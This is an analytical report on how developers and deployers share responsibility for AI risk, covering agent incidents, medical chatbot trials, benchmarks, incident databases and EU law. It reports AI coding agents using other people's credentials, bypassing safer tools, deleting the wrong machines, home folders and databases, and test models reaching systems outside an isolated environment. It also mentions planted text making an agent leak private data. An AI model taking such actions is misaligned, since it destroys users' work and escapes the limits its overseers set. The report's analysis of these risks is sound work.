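Anthropic had already found similar behaviour in its tests of Opus 4.6. The American Bazaar reported that the model had located and used access tokens belonging to other people, and NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* mentions that the model took risky actions in coding without asking. PocketOS could have learned from these findings that its agent might look for credentials. But Anthropic could not have known which credentials were on a PocketOS computer, or what the agent could destroy with them.

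OpenAI gave a more explicit warning in its GPT-5.6 Sol system card of 9 July 2026. It reported that Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely, and advised people to supervise it on long coding jobs. In one internal case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others, possibly destroying some unsaved work.

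Customers reported losses within about a week. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes three cases. The investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos lost the contents of a live database. A third customer, Joey Kudish, had to restore files from backups after the agent finished its task and began a clean-up he had not requested.

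Thibault Sottiaux, who helps lead work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explained the file deletions in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Most occurred when people gave Codex full access to the computer, without a sandbox (an isolated area that limits what a program can access) and without automatic review of its actions. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that points to the user's home folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. That mistake doesn't explain the loss of Lemos's database, which the agent attributed to destructive tests it had run in error. But Lemos had also used full access, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*.

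OpenAI's safety claims rest partly on the sandbox. In its 2025 card for GPT-5-Codex, an earlier coding model, OpenAI listed sandboxing among the product's safeguards. A company that cites such a card after switching off the sandbox is relying on a protection it has removed.

The company's instructions to the agent can also make overreach more likely. OpenAI saw more overreach from Sol when the system prompt stressed persistence. With earlier models, OpenAI added cautious instructions during both testing and release to stop the models overwriting data. A business that wrote its own prompts for one of those models may not have got the behaviour the card described.

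These cases don't show how common such losses are. OpenAI investigated only "a handful" of reports, and nobody has published the number of comparable jobs that went well. Newer models also do better in tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarizes results from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports failure rates of 25.0% for Opus 4.5 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview in a test of destructive actions on live systems. In another test, where testers supplied the start of the model's response, Mythos Preview still acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6.

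### Limits outside the model

Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, recommends enforcing permissions and approval rules outside the model and giving each agent its own identity, so that it never borrows a person's credentials. He would drop most of these controls for an agent that only reads, if its errors do little harm and someone can correct them before anyone acts on them. His main concern is how much damage an agent can do before somebody stops it.

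A deployer has to know what the agent can reach, and even a developer can get this wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from a test environment that OpenAI had considered highly isolated.

The retailer should therefore test the limits it sets for the agent as well as write them down. An employee can log in with the agent's credentials and try to open another customer's order, exceed the refund limit or delete a record. The employee should try every route to each action. Railway now blocks AI agents from running its command for deleting individual files, but the PocketOS agent had bypassed Railway's safer tools by calling the API directly.

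These tests go out of date. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, and that the certificate lapse when the agent's tools or environment change. Even without such a scheme, the retailer can repeat its own tests whenever it connects something new.

The retailer can also make some mistakes reversible. If the agent's refunds wait a day before any money leaves, staff can cancel the bad ones without having to approve each one in advance. A delay is less practical for replies to customers, who expect a quick answer, and nobody can take back an email that has revealed someone's address. The retailer therefore needs a check on replies before the agent sends them.

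## How do the users and the setting change the risk?

Unlike testers, some of the retailer's customers will leave out the order number or describe the wrong fault. Some will also misread the agent's reply. A careless answer can do more harm to the few who are children or in distress. The setting matters too, since an error that costs a clothes shop one refund might injure someone if the shop sold car seats. The best evidence on incomplete questions and misread answers comes from medicine, because researchers there have compared models working alone with people using them.

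### Patients with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read a medical scenario, such as a sudden severe headache at the cinema, and imagined it was happening to them. They then listed the conditions that might explain it and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

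Three groups could each consult one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the best action when working alone |
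|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high.

Participants often gave the model too little information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and participants mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Participants also left relevant conditions out of their final answers about half the time when a model's responses had included them. The models' responses contained an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were correct, which is barely better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

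Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints part of one such exchange, in which GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache to someone with a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light.

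The differences were smaller in choosing what to do. On average, the models alone chose the best action in 56.3% of cases, while participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. The trial therefore shows that a model's score doesn't mean its users will do as well. But it doesn't show that chatbots made people's choices worse, because the control group did about as well as the participants with models.

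Two common kinds of test would not have predicted this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% where participants succeeded less than 20% of the time. When another model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its results for each scenario were unrelated to theirs. A retailer that tests its agent on simulated customers might find software faults but could easily miss replies that real customers misunderstand.

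### Have newer models closed the gap?

The participants used these models between August and October 2024, and all three are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but doubt that this will necessarily help real users.

A larger, more recent experiment suggests that the scaffold can fix part of the problem. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested a symptom checker built on Google's Gemini with 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five sets of instructions for the model. One set let the user lead the conversation, while the other four made the model conduct an interview or continue for a minimum number of turns. Those four versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led version.

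Accuracy here means that the condition diagnosed by the person's own healthcare provider was among the model's top five suggestions. Clinicians checked this for 517 cases, and the system was more accurate than other clinicians working from the same transcripts. An interview therefore helps people give the model the information needed for a diagnosis. But the experiment measured only the model's suggestions, and half the problem in the Oxford trial arose after the model had made a good one. The user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is also no longer current.

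Some tests cover newer models but do not involve users. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six frontier models on 60 cases. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 81.8% with the original prompts to 78.7% when the questions used patients' language and the models answered in free text. The direction of the errors changed more. The models tended more towards underestimating urgency when they had little information, and towards sending people for care too readily when they had objective measurements. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three underestimated the urgency of some cases.

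Neither trial with ordinary people used a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra. Better models probably handle badly worded questions better, but it is still unknown how well people now understand the answers.

Even a better model can't supply some missing information. Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, studied 73 skin cancer patients, with an average age of 72.5, as they practised a 14-step wound dressing. A researcher answered their questions through a voice assistant. Of 160 questions that needed an answer, 67 (41.9%) depended on something the instructions couldn't supply, such as what the patient was holding ("Is this the tape?") or had already done.

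The researchers tested seven language models on the questions. Adding the full procedure and a four-page medical handout cut the average error rate from 68% to 55%, and even the best model made errors on 39% of the questions. But the procedure also made six of the seven models more likely to move on to a later step before anyone had established that the current one was finished. Explicit instructions to avoid such errors reduced but did not eliminate them. GPT-4o graded most of the answers, and people checked a tenth of them, so the exact rates are less certain than the overall pattern.

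The retailer faces a milder version of this problem when a customer asks, "Is this the right charger?" The agent can't learn which charger the customer has from more product manuals. It has to ask for the number printed on the charger or for a photograph.

### The same kind of help for trained users

Trained users can get much more from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Those with a language model made the correct first diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. In one case, 85.3% of the students with a model got the answer and none of the others did.

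The result was less striking when professionals treated real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients in 2025. About half of the officers had help from a model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Independent reviewers found no sign that the model had made care less safe.

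These trials used different tasks and measured different things, so the users' medical training can't account for the whole contrast with the Oxford results. Still, a clinical officer can examine the patient, notice what the model left out and reject a bad suggestion. A developer could truthfully report that its model was safe in the Kenyan clinics, but if a company put the same model into an app for patients, there would be no clinical officer to do these things.

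### Can users check the answer?

A user who can't judge an answer might still be safe if the answer makes its own weak points clear. Developers could in principle test for this, but common benchmarks don't. Vishwarupe and colleagues, who wrote deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), had two outside coders examine 16 benchmarks. The coders scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on whether it measures eight things:

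- handling of unclear requests
- the user's control over how the model works
- help for the user in checking the answer
- memory over several turns
- shared understanding with the user
- who has to notice and repair mistakes
- adaptation to the individual user
- realism of the work setting

All 16 benchmarks scored 0 on help with checking. Only one, a test of agents that use tools, got even partial credit for user control.

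A high score on these benchmarks is therefore no evidence of how well or badly the models help people check. Collecting questions from real users doesn't solve the problem. Chatbot Arena, which lets people compare models in conversation, got partial credit on four of the eight items, while Arena-Hard, built from a selection of Chatbot Arena's prompts, got partial credit on only one.

Vishwarupe and colleagues then tested whether a deployer could add this help through the system prompt. They gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout the same 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. The coders scored the answers without knowing which instructions had produced them. The table covers the questions that left out something important and shows the average score, out of 2, for helping the user check the answer.

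| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask about anything unclear first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for the user to confirm it | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State confidence and assumptions, and suggest ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last set of instructions was meant to produce this kind of help. It worked with Claude, whose 12 transcripts all got the top score. GPT-4o's average score didn't change. Llama scored highest as a plain chatbot, although the differences in its scores could be due to chance.

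So a business that had tested these instructions on Claude could have lost the safeguard by switching to GPT-4o, even without changing its system prompt. Its records would not show the loss unless it tested again. A quick trial might also miss it, because the same instructions work perfectly in the GPT-4o conversation that the paper uses as an illustration, even though the blinded average stayed at 0.33.

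The experiment is small, with 12 transcripts behind each figure, and GPT-4o was already old. The coders also judged only the text of the answers, so the experiment can't show whether real users would have checked anything. But a small sample is enough to show that a safeguard can work on one model and fail on another. The retailer might tell its agent to quote the clause of the returns policy behind each decision, so that customers can dispute mistakes. It should count how often the agent quotes the clause before and after each time it changes the model.

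### Children and people in distress

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested toys with built-in chatbots for its 2025 report *Trouble in Toyland*. One was FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bear told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and it discussed sexual topics in detail. After the report came out, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy stopped selling the bear while it carried out a safety review, and put it back on sale later in November.

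Adults held these conversations to see what the toys would do, so the tests don't show how often a child would hear such things. Even so, the bear went on sale without anyone preventing this behaviour. OpenAI had a policy against endangering minors and could cut off a company that broke it, but it acted only after outsiders had bought the bear and talked to it, a test FoloToy could have done before selling any.

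FoloToy also knew that the person talking was probably a small child, information a general-purpose model usually lacks. GPT-6 Astra's stricter limits for under-18s depend on that information, so a toy's maker would have to give the model the child's age and test whether the limits apply. Even then, limits designed for teenagers may be too loose for a four-year-old, since they could allow advice on how to strike a match safely, which is reasonable for a 16-year-old.

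The choice of model can change the advice that people with mental health problems receive, even if the deployer changes nothing else. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audits the mental health advice of 27 models, using 855 responses from each. It counts how often a response advises consulting a professional and how often it states that the model is not a doctor.

| Model | Advises consulting a professional | States that it is not a doctor |
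|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.6% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 90.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.7% | 47.4% |

Suppose a company runs a wellbeing app on Gemini 3.6 Flash and relies on the model to advise users to see a professional. If its users asked questions similar to those tested, upgrading to Gemini 3.7 Flash would roughly double the share of responses without that advice, from 9.6% to 19.3%. *Curbside Chatbots* treats such differences as each developer's house style.

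A model with a higher figure isn't automatically safer. A stock line about seeing a professional does little for someone in danger tonight, and a clinician might ask some of the questions in the audit. The figures are better evidence of how much a default can change between versions than of which model is best for someone in a crisis. A company with users in crisis should decide what the app must do for them, write it into the instructions or the software, and check it on every new version.

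The retailer can't choose who writes to it, so some of its customers may be vulnerable even though it doesn't sell toys or therapy. One customer might write that she can't buy food until her refund arrives, and another might write something that suggests she could harm herself. The developer has probably trained the model to respond carefully to the second kind of email, but only the retailer can make sure that staff are on duty and that both kinds reach them.

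### One error in two settings

A supplier's error rate isn't enough to assess risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. McDermid and colleagues place a humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. Suppose the robot makes 2,000 arm movements a day, and once in every 100,000 movements the arm fails to stop when it touches something. The arm would fail about 7.3 times a year in either building.

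In the care home, a resident might be within reach during half of the movements, so about 3.7 of those failures a year could hit someone. In the factory, a maintenance worker might be within reach during 1% of them, which gives one such failure about every 14 years. The supplier's figure of one in 100,000 is correct for both customers, but failures that could hit someone are fifty times as frequent in the care home.

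Severity also depends on both the users and the setting. A light blow from a robot arm could break a frail care home resident's hip but only bruise a factory mechanic. The factory could still have the worse accident if only the care home limits the arm's force.

The harm from errors in text also depends on the setting. If the refund agent confuses two products and tells a customer that hers is not affected by a recall, she may keep a jumper that loses its colour or a car seat that fails in a crash. The severity varies far more across industries, and in military use a single misidentified object could lead to deaths. Banks and other regulated firms also face kinds of harm that a general list leaves out.

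### What developers can see

Developers have a strong reply to much of this, because they see far more users than any deployer does. ChatGPT alone receives more than 40 million healthcare questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. If one answer in 10,000 were dangerous, ChatGPT would give 4,000 dangerous answers a day, enough for a developer with good monitoring to find a pattern. OpenAI also tests its models on health questions and conversations with teenagers before release, rather than leaving these harms to its customers.

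A study's size matters most when the harm is rare. If a misunderstanding affects one customer in ten, the retailer has a 96% chance of seeing it at least once by watching 30 customers use its agent. If a harm affects one in 10,000, the chance is only 0.3%. A study with 13,917 people, like Google's, has about a 75% chance of including at least one case of the rarer harm.

A developer's results can also hold for people it did not study. Breda and colleagues worried that Fitbit users might be unusual, so they collected another 1,509 conversations from a general panel of Americans. The panel reported a noticeably different mix of illnesses, but the symptom checker's accuracy was similar, at 72.6% for the panel and 77.7% for the Fitbit users. A clinic that used this exact product for patients like these would have good reason to rely on Google's figures.

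That result depends on keeping the product the same. When outside researchers criticised how ChatGPT Health judged the urgency of medical cases, OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect typical use, because the product is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and give more context (Advisory Board, 2026). This objection is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who reuses OpenAI's results. The retailer's agent may answer each email once and close the case without any follow-up questions.

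A developer also has to look for the right thing in its data. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that companies measure their deployed systems, but point out that clicks, completed tasks and returning users mostly show whether a product meets the company's goals. If a customer misreads a reply, believes she has missed the deadline and gives up on a valid refund, both the developer's and the retailer's logs would show a closed case. The retailer could find such misunderstandings by asking a few dozen customers what they thought the reply meant.

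## Do deployers assess these risks themselves?

A refund that goes to a dishonest customer doesn't prove that the retailer overlooked anything. The retailer may have considered the risk, set a $50 limit and accepted an occasional loss. To show that a deployer missed a risk because it relied on the developer's work, an investigator would have to establish four things:

- A careful deployer could have foreseen the harm.
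- The developer's documents left the risk out, or flagged it without assessing it for this kind of use.
- The deployer's own assessment left it out too.
- The harm then happened, or nearly did.

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds, and customers start claiming refunds for parcels they never posted. This fraud is well known in retail, but OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't cover it. If the retailer assessed only prompt injection and the agent pays the claims, the retailer has overlooked a foreseeable risk and lost money as a result.

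Real cases are rarely so clear, mainly because few companies publish their assessments. PocketOS's deleted database nearly meets all four conditions, whereas the marketing emails in Voroshilov's experiment went only to a log. Most of the other evidence covers one or two.

### What do companies that sell agents publish?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, records how much a buyer can learn from public documents. It has 45 fields for each of 30 agents, on topics from price to emergency stops. Of the 1,350 fields, 227 were empty. Empty fields were much more common among the eight on safety, which cover topics such as guardrails, sandboxing and outside testing.

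| Kind of agent | Number of agents | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business platform | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The companies behind 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 agents there was no information on third-party testing. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models, so no company in the sample that built on another company's model had published such a card.

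Most of the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so their makers could point to the model developer's documents instead. Leon Staufer, the study's lead author, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026) that many companies "tick the AI safety box by focusing on the large language model underneath".

The business platforms leave part of the work to their customers. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about built-in protection. Seven of the 13 platforms describe ways to set up guardrails but no sandbox or other containment.

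On HubSpot's agent builder, a customer fills in a template and the platform picks an OpenAI model. HubSpot adds a protective layer around the model and has had an outside firm test its security, but it doesn't disclose the method or the results. It restricts agents more through tool permissions and user roles than through content filters. Staufer and colleagues observe that HubSpot can't anticipate every use, while the customer can't inspect how the model behaves. If the retailer built its refund agent this way, OpenAI, HubSpot and the retailer would all affect how the agent behaved, and the agent would lack any guardrail that the retailer hadn't switched on.

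These findings describe the products as of 31 December 2025. Some companies may have filled gaps since then, but no later edition of the AI Agent Index has recorded such changes. Its website still offered the 2025 edition in June 2026.

### Unpublished is not the same as undone

A company can test a product thoroughly and keep the results to itself. Staufer and colleagues allow for this by writing "None found" where they found no public information and "None" only where they could confirm that something was absent. They also gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% replied, and the replies had substance for just four of the 30 agents. A company with good unpublished results could easily have mentioned them, although some may have ignored the email.

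A more serious limit is that the Index covers the companies that sell agents, so it can't show what a shop or a hospital did before using one. In surveys, many deployers say they assess AI in some way.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. The reviews were periodic in 40% of organisations and one-time in 24%. About a third had no process. In PwC's 29th Global CEO Survey, 51% of companies had formalised their approach to AI risk.

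These figures make it hard to argue that deployers generally do nothing, but they are self-reported and give little detail about what the assessments cover. A bank could truthfully tell the World Economic Forum that it assesses AI security because it checks where a vendor stores its data, even if it has not tested whether the vendor's assistant gives customers bad advice.

Some deployers don't know which of their vendors use AI, and they can hardly assess a system they don't know they have bought. MBA NewsLink's *Ncontracts* describes a survey of 173 financial services professionals, of whom 72% said they were only partially aware of which vendors used AI. None felt extremely confident about managing the risk. Ncontracts, which ran the survey, sells software for managing such risks, so it benefits when financial firms worry about them.

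In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when buyers ask vendors about their AI products. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, gives vendors a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions. The researchers analysed 39 completed sheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

The vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 sheets got the top score on that. But 21 sheets contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a performance measure without giving a number. Another vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A city that read this could not tell what questions the vendor had asked, or whether its own residents would ask similar ones.

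The interviews partly support the objection. Many of the sheets are public, and vendors worry about lawsuits and competitors, so they may tell a buyer more in private. One city privacy specialist said a vendor had answered as well as it could because it "felt safe in the relationship with us".

Private answers, however, help only buyers who can judge them, and both vendors and agencies acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise. Agencies often rely instead on security and quality certificates, which cover a company's general practices, not how its model behaves. When asked on the FactSheet about conditions in which its product worked badly, one vendor replied that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". That is a fair answer, but the agency must then do the assessment it had hoped to get from the vendor.

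Perhaps half to two-thirds of organisations have some formal process for AI risk, but much less is known about whether these processes cover the risks that depend on the organisation's own deployment.

### What companies told their investors

Companies listed in the United States have to describe their important risks to investors and can be liable for misleading them. Their filings are dated, so a reader can check what a company had disclosed before something went wrong.

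Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies that supplied or used the systems. They sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into 24 types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 45% of the incidents. The share was 58% where the company had only supplied the system, 38% where it had both supplied and used it, and 24% where it had only used it.

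One would expect a gap like this if deployers left AI risks to their suppliers, but it may partly reflect which companies fall into each group. Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, and it would usually appear only as a supplier because the analysis doesn't count private drivers as deployers. Another reason, Allmendinger and colleagues suggest, is that deployers may cover AI under general warnings about defective products.

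An investor filing is also a poor substitute for a risk assessment. A hospital chain might test its transcription software carefully and decide that the remaining risk is too small to interest investors. Another company might copy a standard paragraph about AI errors and test nothing. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a precedent from cybersecurity, where the link between companies' warnings and their later breaches weakened after official guidance in 2011 led firms to disclose the risk regardless of their exposure.

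For the same reason, it's unclear how much companies have improved. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may be thinking harder about AI, or their lawyers may just be listing more risks. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. This evidence also leaves out most deployers, since 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents collected involved no company registered with the US securities regulator.

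### A warning that hospitals and their supplier worked around

A deployer can also know about a risk and deploy the system anyway. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model. Its model card warned that transcripts might include words nobody had spoken and recommended against using the model in high-risk settings where errors could seriously affect decisions.

In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla to transcribe and summarise consultations. Nabla estimated that the tool had handled seven million visits. Earlier that year, Koenecke and colleagues had found in *Careless Whisper* that about 1% of the transcripts they tested contained invented phrases or sentences. Nearly 40% of the inventions were potentially harmful, for example by adding violence or a false detail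 about a person. The test recordings were not medical consultations, and Nabla had fine-tuned the model on medical language, so the rate in hospitals could have been higher or lower.

Nabla told the Associated Press that it knew about the problem and was working on it, and that clinicians had to check and approve each note. But its tool deleted the original recording, which the company said was for data safety. A doctor who doubted a sentence in the note could check it only against their own memory. Deleting the recording avoided a privacy risk but weakened the check that the notes' safety depended on.

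Nabla, the integrator, had considered the danger, and the Associated Press identified no patient injured by a false note, so this case does not establish that a risk was missed. The contents of the hospitals' own assessments are unknown. The case is better evidence that a developer's warning may have no effect on use. OpenAI could suspend the toy maker FoloToy from its service, but it had released Whisper for anyone to download and run. After the report, OpenAI said that it was studying how to reduce such errors and used feedback in model updates. This work might improve the next version but would not restore a deleted recording.

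### How much recorded harm comes from deployment choices?

Public databases now hold thousands of AI incidents, mostly drawn from the news. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to classify reports from one of them, the AI Incident Database. According to MIT, almost all count as post-deployment and only 2% as pre-deployment.

The label records when the harm happened, not why, so this figure is not the share of harm that deployers cause. A model that picked up a false belief in training, for example, also does its damage after release. About half of the incidents were intentional, which suggests misuse more than a deployer's mistake. The severity ratings are also uncertain. When two experts rated the same ten incidents, their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

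Many incidents also have more than one cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) separates the system's design, the context (including the tools available to the agent) and the agent's errors of understanding or decision. In one example, planted text makes an agent send a user's private information to a stranger. Either cleaning the input better or blocking the agent from websites known to carry such text might have prevented this. An analyst could therefore blame either the system or the context, and the percentages for each cause need not add up to 100. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent.

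*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed collection of incidents involving agents, with 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. These include demonstrations by researchers as well as real losses. Someone suffered actual harm in 184 of them, and 87 of those (47%) involved no attacker. For instance, agents ran destructive commands or published things nobody had told them to publish. Some of the 184 records concern physical machines that don't use generative AI, so the share of harmful incidents without an attacker may differ for agents like the retailer's.

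A company that tests only for attacks would miss this kind of failure. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a widely known set of 1,054 tests for agents, and found that in every test an attacker plants an instruction. The retailer's agent could pass all of them and still refund the wrong order because two customers have the same surname.

The registry can't show how many of these failures came from deployment choices. For all 487 records, the agent's level of access to its tools is unknown, and for 390 the sources have no information on how any safeguards performed. Without those facts, nobody can judge whether narrower permissions would have prevented the harm. The registry also doesn't count agents that ran without trouble, so it can't provide a failure rate. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

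*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) places most of the responsibility on developers rather than deployers. The researchers compared the traits of AI systems in workplace incidents with the traits 202 workers wanted for the same tasks. For example, a lawyer might want a practical system for drafting a contract and get an imaginative one that invents cases. The researchers tied 83% of the incidents to such mismatches. They then surveyed 197 developers and attributed the mismatch to developers' preferences for 74% of the mismatched tasks.

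If that is right, better assessment by deployers would treat a symptom of poor design. But "developer" here means an engineer who builds AI systems for particular jobs. That includes many integrators, so the 74% doesn't separate the company that trained the model from the one that built the product. The surveyed developers had not necessarily built the systems in the incidents, either. A language model, GPT-5, judged from news reports whether each incident would still have happened if the system had had the opposite trait. Even where developers had given a system the wrong traits for a task, someone else may have chosen to use it for that task, which is a deployment decision.

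### What the databases leave out

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three quantities. In symbols:

N = E × h × r

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use the systems, the rate of harm per use, and the share of harms that someone reports. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a 55% rise in incidents, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. That rise alone doesn't show whether harm per use went up or down. Assuming the share reported stayed the same, harm per use fell by about 22% if use doubled over that year, but rose by about 29% if use grew by only 20%.

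One entry can also represent one person or many thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. They estimated that those entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

Uneven reporting also distorts comparisons between causes. The databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events covered in English relative to slow or scattered harm. A famous chatbot's bizarre answer is more likely to make the news than a shop's wrongly rejected refund. Suppose deployment choices caused 800 of 1,000 harms and model faults caused the other 200, and journalists reported 1% of the harms from deployment choices and 10% of those from model faults. The database would then hold 8 harms from deployment choices and 20 from model faults, so deployment would seem to account for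 29% of the harms instead of 80%. If journalists reported harms from deployment choices at the higher rate, the database would exaggerate the role of deployment.

Public reports are especially likely to miss problems that companies find themselves. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents and found that outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators had detected 95% of them. A company that finds a fault and quickly fixes it has little reason to make it public.

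Mumtaz and colleagues also found evidence of a data protection impact assessment, which EU law requires before some risky uses of personal data, in only 0.4% of incidents. More deployers may have done one, because the researchers looked for evidence in incident reports, and a news story about a faulty welfare algorithm would seldom mention an assessment even if the agency had written one. The researchers accept that missing documentation can reflect either a real failure or a limit of the reporting.

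In the researchers' most striking comparison, 87.5% of incidents that companies detected themselves showed at least partial compliance with the EU's monitoring rules, against 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. But the researchers used the method of detection as part of their evidence of monitoring, which made a large gap almost inevitable. The company-detected group also contained only 24 incidents.

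No current source gives a trustworthy figure for the share of AI harm that comes from deployment choices. The retailer can still find out for its own agent by recording, after each bad refund, which tools the agent had, what limit applied, what the customer wrote and whether an employee approved the payment. If most of the losses come from claims for parcels that never arrived, connecting the warehouse's records would help more than buying a better model.

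## What does the law require of each party?

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom requires every business to assess an AI system before using it. EU law assigns duties by role and type of use. The main US state laws on frontier AI apply to the largest developers, while UK regulators apply existing law to whoever uses the system.

### What must a developer tell its customers?

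Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give information about those models to the integrators that build on them. For models released before that date, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The information must give integrators a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and allow them to meet their own legal duties. The minimum contents, listed in Annex XII, include the tasks the model is meant for, the developer's acceptable use policy, how the model interacts with other software, the maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

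That list doesn't include test results. Article 53 requires a developer to document them and provide them on request to the EU's AI Office and national regulators, but not to customers. An integrator could argue that it needs the results to understand a model's limitations, and the developer could reply that the Act protects its trade secrets. So the retailer is entitled to learn how to connect a model to its refund tool, but has a much weaker claim to learn how often the model followed planted instructions in tests. OpenAI and Anthropic publish such figures anyway.

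Under Article 53, the developer also owes this information only to those who build systems on its model, not to deployers that buy a finished product. A clinic that buys a transcription tool depends on whatever the tool's maker passes on.

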